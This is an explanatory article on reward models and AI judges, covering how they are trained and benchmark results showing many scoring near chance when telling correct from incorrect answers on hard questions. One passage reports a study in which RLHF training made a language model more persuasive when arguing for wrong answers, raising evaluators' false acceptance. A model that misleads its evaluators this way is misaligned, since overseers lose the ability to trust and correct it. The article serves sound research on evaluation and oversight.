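# Reward models and AI judges near chance on hard correctness comparisons

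## Judges, reward models and what chance means

Reward models and judges are AI systems that grade the answers of other AI systems. Developers build both from large language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, mainly because human graders are slow and expensive. A reward model takes a question and an answer and returns a number, with higher numbers meant to indicate better answers. A judge is a language model that reads a question with one or more answers and states in text which answer is better or whether a given answer is correct. The model that wrote the answers is called the generator.

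*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) lists three uses for AI graders. Graders rank competing models, pick the best of several candidate answers to a question, and supply the reward when developers train a model by trial and error. Each use assumes that the grader can tell a good answer from a bad one, but the paper found that many strong models of 2024 scored only slightly above random guessing on hard questions with a definite right answer. The score expected from random guessing depends on how the grader works and what exactly it is asked to do.

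### How graders reach a verdict

InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, is a well-documented example of how developers make a reward model. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, showed them between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and had them rank the answers by preference. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, each with a preferred answer and a rejected one. The reward model was itself a language model, except that it put out a single number where it would normally put out words. Training adjusted those numbers so that the gap between two scores gave the log odds of a contractor preferring one answer to the other. If r_A and r_B are the scores of answers A and B, then

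P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

The reward model's probability that a person prefers one answer to another is the logistic function of the difference between the answers' scores. Equal scores give a probability of 50 per cent, a lead of 1 gives about 73 per cent, and a lead of 3 gives about 95 per cent. For each pair, the training penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the answer the person chose. With a lead of 3, the penalty is about 0.05 if the person agreed and about 3.05 if the person preferred the other answer, so the penalty is far larger for confident mistakes than for uncertain ones.

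A reward model's preference between two answers depends only on the difference between their scores. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that adding the same constant to every score leaves all the preference probabilities unchanged. A score of 4 therefore means nothing by itself, so it can't show that the answer is correct. The human rankings used to train reward models are also inconsistent. The contractors who ranked answers for InstructGPT agreed with one another 72.6 per cent of the time.

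A judge does not need any of this training. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, prompted existing chat models to compare two answers, score a single answer, or grade with the help of a reference solution. OpenAI's GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80 per cent of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. Many developers then began to use judges in place of reward models, as Lambert recounts, and some groups fine-tuned language models specifically for judging. The two kinds of grader overlap, since a model that produces a reward by writing a critique or a verdict is a generative reward model.

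### Choosing within a pair and marking one answer

Suppose the question is how many ways six people can sit round a circular table if Ana and Ben must not sit next to each other. Two solutions both start with 5! = 120 seatings in all, since rotating the whole table does not make a new seating. To count the seatings to exclude, both treat Ana and Ben as a single unit, which gives 4! = 24 arrangements. Solution A then doubles the 24, since Ana can sit on Ben's left or right, and gets the correct answer, 120 − 48 = 72. Solution B leaves out the doubling and gets 120 − 24 = 96. The two solutions are otherwise the same, including their layout and confident tone.

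A grader that sees both solutions and knows that exactly one is correct can look for the line where they differ and judge only that line. A grader that sees only Solution B has to check every step, notice that one is missing, and decide whether the solution is correct. Anything that labels a single answer correct or incorrect is a verifier. It may be a program that compares the final number with a known result, a suite of tests for code, or a model.

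A reward model that ranks answers well may still be poor at verifying them. One trained on preferences might score the correct solution above the incorrect one for every question in a test, yet have no cut-off that separates correct from incorrect solutions across questions, because its scores have no natural zero. Lambert distinguishes this kind of model from an outcome reward model, which learns from answers individually labelled correct or incorrect and outputs a probability of correctness.

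Pairwise accuracy, the usual measure for the pair task, is the share of pairs in which the grader chooses the correct answer over the incorrect one. Tossing a coin gives 50 per cent on average, but a grader can also score 50 per cent without choosing at random. A grader that always picks the answer shown first gets half the pairs right if the correct answer comes first half the time. So does one that always picks the longer answer, if length is unrelated to correctness in that set of pairs. A score at chance may therefore come from consistently applying an irrelevant rule, or from doing well on some questions and badly on others.

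Random guessing can also score above or below 50 per cent by luck. About 95 per cent of the time, it will score between roughly 45 and 55 per cent on a test of 350 pairs, and between about 35 and 65 per cent on a test of 40. The 50 per cent baseline applies when the judge gives one verdict per pair and cannot call a tie. The baseline is different if the test shows each pair in both orders and requires a consistent verdict.

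Measuring a verifier takes two figures instead of one. The true positive rate is the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, and the false positive rate is the share of incorrect answers that it accepts. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) defines chance as the two rates being equal, at whatever level. If a verifier accepts 60 per cent of correct answers and 60 per cent of incorrect ones, its acceptance of an answer gives no information about whether the answer is correct, and the gap between the rates, known as Youden's index, is zero.

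Simple accuracy can hide a verifier's inability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, especially on hard problems. If a model solves only 5 in 100 problems, a verifier that rejects every answer is right 95 per cent of the time, but its verdicts don't help identify the correct answers because its true and false positive rates are both zero.

The two notions of chance coincide when a verifier marks both answers in a pair separately, chooses the one it accepts, and picks at random if it accepts both or neither. If its errors on the two answers are independent, its pairwise accuracy is 50 per cent plus half the gap between the rates at which it accepts correct and incorrect answers. Rates of 80 and 30 per cent give a pairwise accuracy of 75 per cent, and equal rates give 50 per cent.

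### What developers do with the grades

The simplest use of a judge or reward model, beyond ranking models, is picking the best of several answers. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, tried this on grade-school arithmetic. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem from a generator, labelled each solution by whether its final answer was correct, and trained a verifier to predict the label. At test time the verifier ranked 100 new solutions to each problem, and the system returned the top one. This improved results about as much as making the generator 30 times bigger.

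The argument for the method rested partly on the premise that verifying a solution is generally easier than generating one. That was plausible for these problems, which Cobbe and colleagues described as solvable by a bright middle-school student. Even on these problems, some solutions that reached the right answer through flawed reasoning were labelled correct, because the labels depended only on the final answer. Performance also rose only up to about 400 candidates per problem and then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues attributed the fall to the risk that a wider search finds wrong solutions that the verifier rates highly.

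In training, the grades change the model, which is called the policy. A widely used procedure is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. For each question, the policy writes a group of answers (64 in that paper), and a reward model or a verifier scores them. GRPO subtracts the group's mean score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage, which is positive if the answer scored above the mean and negative if it scored below (*OR Else*, 2026). An update then raises the probability of answers with positive advantages and lowers that of the others. If two answers out of eight receive a 1 and six receive a 0, the mean is 0.25, and the advantages are about +1.7 for the two and −0.6 for the six. If the grader gives the two 1s to wrong answers, the advantages are the same, and the update makes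 those errors more likely. If all eight receive the same score, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group.

### Liking an answer and knowing that it is right

Human preference is the right thing to measure for much of what chatbots produce. A reader can say which of two travel posts is more engaging, and hardly any fact could prove that choice wrong. But the answer to the seating problem is 72 even if every reader prefers Solution B. Tan and colleagues therefore want graders to put factual and logical correctness before style, and they doubt that crowd workers can supply the labels for difficult questions. Someone who cannot follow a derivation in the time allowed may well choose the answer that looks more plausible, or the longer one.

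Agreement with human preferences is therefore weak evidence that a judge can spot errors. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4, which had matched human preferences well, did poorly at judging mathematics. With the default prompt, it accepted an incorrect answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. The trials covered only ten questions, each judged with the answers in both orders. Still, GPT-4 could solve some of the problems when asked them separately, but the answers it was judging misled it.

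*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) shows that people under time pressure are not a dependable fallback. RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is training against a reward that stands in for human judgement. The team hired 35 people, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, to assess a model's answers to questions about long passages. Each question had two options, and the evaluators had three minutes to decide which was right. They misjudged 42.9 per cent of the model's answers before RLHF and 58.5 per cent after it, when the reward came from a model of human ratings for this task. Random guessing would have given an error rate of 50 per cent. Their false positive rate, the share of wrong answers they judged correct, rose from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent, while the model had hardly become more accurate. Training had made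 the model more persuasive when it argued for wrong answers.

The results for programming were similar. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests, but their error rate still rose from 31.3 to 45.7 per cent.

These were small models by present standards, and the time limits caused much of the raters' error. Readers without a time limit had determined the correct options, so people were able to answer the questions. But brief checks by paid workers fairly represent how developers collect ratings in bulk, and more time helps only if the worker could in principle follow the argument.

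Where an answer key exists, developers may not need a reward model or judge. A program can compare a final number with the known result or run code against a set of tests, and much recent progress in models' mathematical and coding ability has come from such rewards. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) note in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, a survey of where training rewards come from, that many tasks of practical importance have no such check. Developers use reward models and judges for these tasks, though the scores are only a proxy for what they want. Human grading grows more expensive as answers get longer, and near the limits of expert knowledge, experts may need a model's help to find the mistakes. If the judge is near chance on the same answers that people cannot check, it is unclear what could supervise the model.

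## The 2024 finding that strong judges score near 50 per cent

The main evidence that judges can do little better than guess comes from JudgeBench, a test that Tan and colleagues released in October 2024 and published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. It consists of 350 pairs of answers to hard questions. Each pair has one correct and one incorrect answer, both by the same model. GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, chose the correct answer in 50.86 per cent of the pairs when the prompt simply asked which answer was better.

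### Building the pairs

Tan and colleagues started from questions with known answers that could be checked automatically. The knowledge questions came from MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 college-level exam questions in 14 subjects, with up to ten options per question. The logic puzzles and competition mathematics came from LiveBench, and the programming contest problems came from LiveCodeBench.

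GPT-4o then wrote several answers to each question, and a program marked them. The team kept only the questions that had both a correct and an incorrect answer. It had started with 100 MMLU-Pro questions from each subject, 1,400 in total, and 347 remained. The team drew 11 pairs from each subject, which made 154 knowledge pairs, and added 98 pairs for reasoning, 56 for mathematics and 42 for coding.

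The questions were chosen this way on the hypothesis that if a model gets a question right on only some attempts, it probably has no firm grasp of the problem and should struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

Some answers failed the automatic check only because of their format. The instructions for MMLU-Pro asked for the letter of the chosen option five times in a row. For one anatomy question, GPT-4o chose the right muscle but wrote "IIIIi" instead of "IIIII", so the program marked the answer wrong. Paired with a correct answer, it would have differed only by a typo. To remove such cases, the team had a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, mark the responses again using the known answer, then discarded any response that the model and the program marked differently. The two marks matched for 97.7 per cent of GPT-4o's 7,000 answers to the exam questions.

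One of the resulting pairs is about the capacity of a noisy communication channel, which is the most information it can carry each time it is in use. The formula is

capacity = ½ log₂(1 + signal power / noise power)

The noise power is 1, and the question limits the channel's output power to 2. The incorrect answer uses 2 as the signal power, which gives ½ log₂ 3, or about 0.79 bits. But the output is the signal plus the noise, so the signal power is only 1 and the capacity is ½ log₂ 2, or 0.5 bits. Both answers use the right formula and read like routine textbook solutions. A judge can find the mistake only by noticing that the limit applies to the output.

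Tan and colleagues used GPT-4o to write both answers in each pair. They decided against the simpler method of taking the correct answer from one model and the incorrect answer from another, because a weaker model's mistakes might be too easy to spot and a judge could go by differences in style without checking the content. Judges also tend to favour their own answers, which is hard to correct for when several models have written the pairs. With GPT-4o as the only generator, the answers were also almost equal in length, averaging 562 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) when correct and 561 when incorrect. The drawback is that GPT-4o in particular was unreliable on all of these questions, which put it at a disadvantage as a judge.

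### What the judges scored

Each judge compared every pair of answers twice, with the order swapped the second time. It got credit if it chose the correct answer both times, or chose it once and declared a tie the other time. Contradictory verdicts and double ties counted as wrong, so a judge that guessed at random each time would score well below 50 per cent.

The team tried GPT-4o with two main prompts. With the plain prompt, it had to name the better answer without explaining its choice. With the other, taken from a test called Arena-Hard, it had to write its own answer first, compare both candidates with that answer, and then give a verdict. The Arena-Hard prompt raised its score from 50.86 to 56.57 per cent. The table gives some of the scores Tan and colleagues reported, in per cent. All the general-purpose models below the first row used the Arena-Hard prompt.

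| Grader | Knowledge | Reasoning | Mathematics | Coding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 44.16 | 47.96 | 66.07 | 61.90 | 50.86 |
| GPT-4o, own answer first | 50.65 | 54.08 | 75.00 | 59.52 | 56.57 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 62.34 | 66.33 | 66.07 | 64.29 | 64.29 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 55.84 | 54.08 | 69.64 | 50.00 | 56.86 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | 49.35 | 42.86 | 64.29 | 26.19 | 47.14 |
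| Skywork 70B, fine-tuned judge | 55.84 | 55.10 | 73.21 | 47.62 | 57.43 |
| Skywork 27B, reward model | 59.74 | 66.33 | 83.93 | 50.00 | 64.29 |
| InternLM2 20B, reward model | 62.34 | 69.39 | 66.07 | 50.00 | 63.43 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best among the models not built to reason at length. Small models did much worse. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 scored 40.86 per cent, and Claude 3 Haiku scored 33.14 per cent. ChatEval, a method in which two copies of GPT-4o discuss each pair before scoring it, reached only 34.00 per cent.

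Scores varied widely between subjects. When GPT-4o wrote its own answer first, it was right on three-quarters of the mathematics pairs but only about half of the knowledge pairs. Knowledge pairs make up 44 per cent of the test, so a different mix of subjects would have produced different overall scores. The low knowledge score does not seem to be due to chance in which pairs the team sampled. When they enlarged that part of the test from 154 pairs to 770, GPT-4o's score fell from 50.65 to 46.49 per cent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rose slightly to 63.25 per cent, and the ranking of the six models they tried stayed the same.

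Eight of the ten judges that developers had fine-tuned for judging scored between 13.14 and 40.29 per cent, but these scores are a weaker measure of their ability to recognise a correct answer than they seem. PandaLM, which scored lowest, declared a tie in 479 of its 700 verdicts. It and the JudgeLM models could read only 2,048 tokens at a time, which was often too few for two full answers, so the team cut off the beginnings. JudgeLM's smallest version gave inconsistent verdicts on about 60 per cent of the pairs when the order of the answers changed.

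The two exceptions were judges from the developer Skywork, at 53.43 and 57.43 per cent. Both scored higher than the Llama models Skywork built them from, the smaller one by more than 12 points. The larger one gave inconsistent verdicts on 18 per cent of pairs when the order of the answers was swapped, and it never gave a tie, so it was right on about 70 per cent of the pairs where its verdicts were consistent.

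### Reward models on the same pairs

The order of the answers does not affect a reward model's scores, so its chance level is the ordinary 50 per cent. The five reward models that Tan and colleagues tested scored between 59.43 and 64.29 per cent overall. Guessing on 350 pairs rarely gets above 55 per cent, so all five had some ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

On coding, however, four of the five reward models scored exactly 50 per cent, or 21 pairs out of 42, and the fifth got 23. With so few pairs, a grader whose true accuracy was 60 per cent could easily get 21 right. The result shows that these reward models were not good at comparing programs, but not that they had no ability at all.

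Skywork's 27-billion-parameter reward model matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a reward model with 2 billion parameters reached 59.43 per cent. Tan and colleagues took such results as a sign that developers can train a weak model as a specialised grader for a stronger one. The comparison somewhat favours the reward models, though, because Claude had to reach the right verdict with the two answers shown in both orders.

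Reward models had scored much higher on older pairs. *RewardBench* (2024), the first widely used test for them, contains prompts on chat, safety and reasoning, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. Its reasoning part compares correct with incorrect mathematical solutions and working code with buggy code. The strongest model scored 97 per cent on those pairs. The best reward model on JudgeBench scored 64 per cent, even though JudgeBench took its reward models from RewardBench's top performers.

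Tan and colleagues blamed contamination for the high scores, since developers often train reward models on public collections of graded mathematical solutions like those in RewardBench. That is plausible, but the JudgeBench pairs were also harder by design, and the comparison does not separate the effect of contamination from that of difficulty.

### Preference Proxy Evaluations

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, October 2024) introduced another test, Preference Proxy Evaluations, which is built in a similar way but on a larger scale. One part is based on human votes and the other on correctness. The correctness part covers five existing tests: MMLU-Pro, MATH (competition problems), GPQA (graduate-level science questions), MBPP-Plus (short Python tasks) and IFEval (which checks whether an answer follows precise instructions).

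Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini each wrote 32 answers per question, and the tests' own checking programs marked them. Frick and colleagues dropped questions on which all 32 answers were right or all were wrong, and in most cases also those on which fewer than 10 per cent or more than 90 per cent were right. From each remaining set of 32 they drew five pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer by the same model, which gave roughly 2,500 pairs for each of the five tests. The graders saw each pair once, in random order, so guessing gives 50 per cent.

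The results depended heavily on the subject. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using the Arena-Hard prompt, chose the correct answer in 86 per cent of the MATH pairs and 81 per cent of the MMLU-Pro pairs. It scored 63 per cent on GPQA, the best of any grader, while the others ranged from 53 to 59. Sonnet scored 58 per cent on IFEval and 54 on MBPP-Plus. The reward model Athene-RM-70B had the highest average over all five tests, at 69 per cent.

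Near-chance judging therefore also appeared outside JudgeBench, mainly on graduate-level science and code. Most of the GPQA scores were low but above 50 per cent, and luck is unlikely to explain them. With 2,500 independent pairs, a difference of about 2 points from chance would be unusual. Several pairs come from the same question, so a safer margin is 4 points, and most graders exceeded it. But the same paper is also evidence against any claim that judges of 2024 were near chance on hard questions in general. Both tests took their knowledge questions from MMLU-Pro, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81 per cent on Preference Proxy Evaluations and 62 per cent on JudgeBench. Preference Proxy Evaluations used answers from weaker models, and Claude had to judge each pair correctly only once.

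The prompt also affected scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on the MATH pairs dropped from 86 to 63 per cent with the simpler prompt from a test called AlpacaEval. A judge may therefore score low because the prompt asked it to do little work before giving its verdict.

The MBPP-Plus scores may have a simpler cause, a bias towards long answers. Nine of the 15 combinations of grader and prompt scored 54 per cent or less on that dataset, and one reward model, InternLM2 7B, scored 44. A baseline that favours the longer answer scored 31 per cent, so the longer program was usually wrong. Leaving aside ties, always choosing the shorter program would have scored about 69 per cent, better than every grader but one. Any grader with a general bias towards long answers would therefore have lost points, even if it could judge some of the code correctly. JudgeBench's answers, by contrast, hardly differed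 in average length.

Frick and colleagues also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 32 programs. For many of the models, the average quality of the chosen program began to fall as the number of candidates grew. Cobbe and colleagues had seen the same pattern in 2021 with grade-school arithmetic.

### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, June 2025) used a different format, giving graders four answers to each prompt. In five of the test's six parts, only one answer was correct, so guessing would score 25 per cent. The extra wrong answers were meant to leave more room between strong reward models' scores and chance. About 70 per cent of the 1,865 prompts are questions that people had put to chatbots and that no earlier test had used. The answers come from about 20 models, with some written by people.

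For the 183 mathematics prompts, the team used majority voting among models to find sets with one correct and three incorrect answers, then checked every set by hand. For the 160 prompts on precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u, a program checked whether each answer complied. The remaining parts cover factual accuracy, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several equally good answers, which have their own scoring rule. In the factual part, the team used an answer only if two language models agreed on whether it was accurate, so this part is a weak test of mistakes that language models in general overlook.

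The best performer, a small reward model called Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 84.1 per cent, with 77.6 on mathematics and 66.3 on precise instructions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as a judge, scored 89.8 on mathematics. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scored 74.9 on mathematics and 41.9 on precise instructions. Many of the leading reward models also scored around 40 per cent on precise instructions.

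These figures are hard to compare with pairwise scores without some conversion. If a grader is w times as likely to choose the correct answer as any particular wrong one, it will be right on w/(w + 3) of the sets of four and w/(w + 1) of pairs. A score of 40 per cent on sets of four then corresponds to a pairwise accuracy of about 67 per cent (w = 2), and a score of 70 per cent to about 88 per cent (w = 7). Real graders may not fit this model exactly, so these conversions are only a rough guide.

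Skywork's 27-billion-parameter reward model, which had scored 64.29 per cent on JudgeBench, scored 70.5 on RewardBench 2's mathematics part and 40.3 on instructions. On this conversion, its mathematics result is close to the 83.93 per cent it scored on JudgeBench's mathematics pairs. RewardBench 2 therefore showed weaknesses in checking precise instructions, but it did not reproduce the finding that leading models score at chance.

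Malik and colleagues found that leading models scored 20 or more points lower on their benchmark than on the original RewardBench. The format alone explains part of that drop. Under the same assumption, a grader that is right on 90 per cent of pairs would be right on only 75 per cent of sets of four.

RewardBench 2 scores predicted how well a reward model chose among answers. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers to questions from seven other tests. The correlation between a model's score and the quality of its picks was 0.87, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship.

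In training, reward models' scores were much less closely linked to results. The team used 17 reward models to train copies of the same policy. Among the reward models that suited the policy, those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 per cent produced about equally good results. Some of the top scorers did worse than lower-scoring reward models because they came from a different model family than the policy.

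Frick and colleagues ran a related experiment with nine reward models, using each one's preferences to train a copy of Llama 3.1 8B. Visitors to a public website then compared the trained models, casting 12,190 votes. A reward model's accuracy at predicting human preferences correlated more strongly with those votes than its accuracy at choosing correct answers did. Because the votes recorded what people liked, this result is weak evidence of whether the trained models had become more correct.

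### Newer models on the 2024 pairs

All these scores are from models released in 2025 or earlier, and the best current scores are far higher. *Skill-RM* (2026) lists the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B at 80.0 per cent on JudgeBench, compared with 62.29 for Skywork's 2024 reward model of the same size. Norman, Rivera and Hughes ran 21 judges on JudgeBench in spring 2026 for *Reliability without Validity* (2026). Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the labels on 96.4 per cent of pairs and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on 95.6.

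Some of the apparent rise comes from easier scoring, because Norman and colleagues took a single verdict per pair. GPT-4o scored 66.7 per cent under this method, compared with at most 56.57 per cent in the original experiments. It was still about 30 points behind Gemini 3.1 Pro.

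## The view that judges cannot check what they cannot solve

One explanation for GPT-4o's low score on JudgeBench is that it often could not answer the questions itself. On this view, judging a hard answer without a reference answer takes most of the knowledge needed to produce one, so a judge's accuracy falls towards chance as problems become too hard for it to solve. Son, Ko and colleagues (2024) say in *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model* that evaluating an answer to a problem requires solving the problem. If they are right, better solvers should make better judges, and each judge should do worst on the problems it cannot solve. Developers would then struggle to use a judge to supervise a model that solves more problems than the judge does.

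### When checking is easier than solving

Many people expect a judge to be able to check answers it could not find, because checking a solution often takes far less work than finding it. Finding the two prime factors of 8,051 by hand takes a search, but anyone who can multiply can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) mentions factoring and optimisation, where a solver can supply proof that no better solution exists. Suppose 2x + y can be at most 4, x + 2y can be at most 5, and someone claims the largest possible value of x + y is 3. The values x = 1 and y = 2 reach 3. Adding the two limits gives 3x + 3y ≤ 9, so x + y cannot be larger than 3.

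In both examples, the answer comes with a certificate, a short piece of evidence that a simple test can confirm. Running the test requires none of the skill used to find the answer.

Most JudgeBench answers have no certificate. To reject the wrong answer about the noisy channel, a judge has to notice what the power limit applies to, just as a solver does. Long arguments are harder still, because one bad step can ruin them, so a judge has to check every step before accepting the conclusion. If a judge checks each step correctly 98 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it gets through 30 steps without a mistake only about 55 per cent of the time. Proofs are the extreme case, since they often have no final answer to compare. Programs fall in between, because running tests is an easy way to check them, but a judge that only reads the code can't do this.

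A factual claim may have no steps to check. Son and colleagues had an annotator plant false information in good answers to questions in Korean, most of them about Korean culture. They kept 54 answers in which three reviewers all recognised the error. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded these answers one at a time, and each pointed out the error in only 9 of them. Where the annotator had altered only individual words, GPT-4o found the error in 1 of 34 answers and Claude found none. Altering a word can make a statement false and leave the reasoning around it intact, so a judge that does not know the fact has little other evidence of the error.

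The judges did better when they saw the original answer next to the altered one. GPT-4o then identified the error in 26 cases and Claude in 32, probably because the difference between the two texts showed where to look. GPT-4o made up a false reason for telling the answers apart in another 13 cases, and Claude did so in another 16.

### Solving and judging the same questions

Tan and colleagues tested the link between solving and judging by having four models answer the JudgeBench questions themselves. The table compares each model's score on the questions with its score as a judge using the Arena-Hard prompt, both in per cent.

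| Model | Overall, solving | Overall, judging | Mathematics, solving | Mathematics, judging | Coding, solving | Coding, judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.57 | 56.57 | 58.93 | 75.00 | 73.81 | 59.52 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.57 | 64.29 | 60.71 | 66.07 | 88.10 | 64.29 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.71 | 56.86 | 67.86 | 69.64 | 66.67 | 50.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.29 | 47.14 | 37.50 | 64.29 | 64.29 | 26.19 |

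The paper gives Llama 63.27 per cent for solving mathematics questions and 67.86 per cent for solving reasoning puzzles, but these figures are almost certainly swapped, and the table corrects them. A score of 63.27 per cent matches 62 correct answers out of the 98 reasoning questions, but no number of correct answers out of the 56 mathematics questions.

The four models rank in the same order as solvers and as judges, and three of them have overall solving and judging scores within 2 points of each other. Tan and colleagues concluded that a model's ability to judge these pairs correlates strongly with its ability to solve the problems.

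Guessing helps a judge more than a solver, so similar scores do not mean that the models were equally good at both tasks. A solver that guesses on an exam question with ten options is right 10 per cent of the time. A judge that guesses separately for each order of the two answers picks the correct one both times in 25 per cent of cases. If GPT-4o as a judge had known the answer to 54.57 per cent of the questions and guessed on the rest, it would have scored about 66 per cent, but it scored 56.57. The other three models also scored 8 to 11 points below this estimate. Some of the shortfall may come from having to pick the right answer in both orders. A judge can also make the same mistake as the incorrect answer it is shown. This is especially likely for GPT-4o, because Tan and colleagues selected questions that it answered inconsistently.

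The overall scores also combine opposite results in mathematics and coding. All four models did better at judging mathematics than at solving it, though Llama's margin was one question and Claude's was three. On coding, all four did worse as judges. Claude solved 37 of the 42 programming problems but picked the correct program in only 27 of the pairs.

A likely reason is that a judge can solve a mathematics problem and look for its own result among the two final answers. This does not work for code, because two correct programs may look completely different. The judge has to trace what each program does, including on unusual inputs, and being able to write a correct program helps only to a limited extent. The models could solve most of the coding problems but still judged the solutions badly. These results count against the intuition that checking is easier than solving, but they also do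 not fit neatly with the view that judges cannot check what they cannot solve.

### Easy and hard questions in KUDGE

Son and colleagues tested the same judges on easier and harder questions. The easy part of their test, the KUDGE Challenge, uses school and college questions in physics, mathematics, chemistry and geography from the MMLU exam collection. The hard part uses GPQA, the graduate-level science questions that also appear in Preference Proxy Evaluations. A model wrote 32 Korean answers to each question. The team translated one correct and one incorrect answer into English, so that judges could compare the pair in either language. A judge that guessed would pick the correct answer 50 per cent of the time.

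Four judges with at least 70 billion parameters averaged between 70 and 77 per cent on the easy pairs but between 36 and 59 per cent on the hard ones. The best result by any model on the hard pairs in either language was 64.64 per cent, by Llama 3.1 405B in English. Four reward models averaged between 73 and 81 per cent on the easy pairs but between 10 and 27 per cent on the hard ones.

The judges' results roughly fit the incapacity view, but the reward models scored lower than it predicts. A reward model with no ability to judge graduate-level science should score about 50 per cent. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter reward model averaged 9.60, so reversing its choices would have made it right about 90 per cent of the time. Its scores must have followed some feature that was more common in the incorrect answers. Son and colleagues suggest that the reward models did badly because they were smaller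 than the judges, but a difference in size would not produce such a consistent preference for wrong answers. Skywork's reward model of that size scored 64 per cent on JudgeBench, where GPT-4o also wrote the pairs, so the cause may be peculiar to these 99 questions or to how the team prepared the answers.

A second problem with the comparison is that Exaone 3, a model with 7.8 billion parameters, wrote the easy answers, while GPT-4o wrote the hard ones. The judges may have done worse because the questions were harder, because a stronger model's mistakes are harder to spot, or both.

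### Separating difficulty from the strength of the generator

Zhou and colleagues separated these two influences in a much larger experiment. They tested GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, using each model as both generator and verifier. From 12 existing tests, they took 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 exam questions from MMLU-Pro, and 901 problems that required reasoning about short texts or graduate-level science.

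Each of the 15 models answered each problem 64 times. The team defined a problem's difficulty as the average share of correct attempts across the models, so a low score means a hard problem. The verifiers read eight answers per problem from each generator, half of them correct where possible. They judged one answer at a time, without a reference answer, and wrote an explanation followed by a verdict of correct or incorrect.

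When the team divided the problems into four equal groups by difficulty, verifiers accepted a larger share of correct answers on easier problems. This held in all three subjects and across the model families. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in training rewards, reports that 49.0 per cent of correct answers were wrongly rejected in the hardest quarter and 0.6 per cent in the easiest. These rates appear to be GPT-4o's, since Zhou and colleagues used its verdicts to analyse wrong rejections. The share of incorrect answers that verifiers caught showed no consistent relationship with difficulty.

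GPT-4o, acting as the verifier, rejected a small Qwen model's correct answer to one of the hardest problems because it did not match GPT-4o's own wrong answer. In the problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball into Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball into Alice's, and the task is to find the probability that the bags end up with the same contents. Bob has six balls to choose from, and returning either of the two in the colour Alice moved makes the contents match, so the probability is 2/6, or 1/3. GPT-4o counted only the case where Bob returns the very ball Alice had moved, and put the probability at 1/5.

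Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini look for such mistakes in GPT-4o's explanations. On hard problems, 39.1 per cent of the wrong rejections contained a mistake in GPT-4o's own solution. This supports the incapacity view, but GPT-4.1-mini found no such mistake in the other 60 per cent or so. Even when a solution is faulty, the fault may not have caused the rejection, because a verifier that objects to an answer for some other reason may produce a wrong solution while justifying its objection.

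A simple model shows how solving ability would limit a verifier that works in this way. Suppose the verifier solves each problem itself and accepts an answer only if it matches its own. If it solves a share p of the problems, its true positive rate is p. Its false positive rate is q, the chance that it arrives at the same wrong answer as the generator. Youden's index is then

J = p − q

In open-ended mathematics, two wrong answers seldom match by chance, so J is close to p unless the verifier and the generator tend to make the same mistakes. Chance matches are common when a question has only three options. A verifier that always gets such a question wrong never accepts a correct answer, but it accepts half of the wrong ones if it picks between the two wrong options at random. Its J is then 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, which is worse than chance. Zhou and colleagues give this explanation for why their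 verifiers did worse than chance on the hardest language problems, some of which had only three possible answers.

How well verifiers caught wrong answers depended mainly on which model had written them. To compare generators fairly, the team used only problems that every generator had answered wrongly at least once. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68 per cent of the wrong solutions by Llama 3.1 8B, but only 17 per cent of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Gupta and Joshi correctly attribute this drop to generator strength, but they present it and the 49.0 and 0.6 per cent figures as if they all came from a single verifier.

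A verifier that catches 17 per cent of wrong answers accepts the other 83 per cent. Even if it accepts every correct answer, J, the difference between its acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers, is only 0.17. If its errors on the two answers in a pair are independent, its pairwise accuracy is at most 58.5 per cent, close to what GPT-4o scored on JudgeBench.

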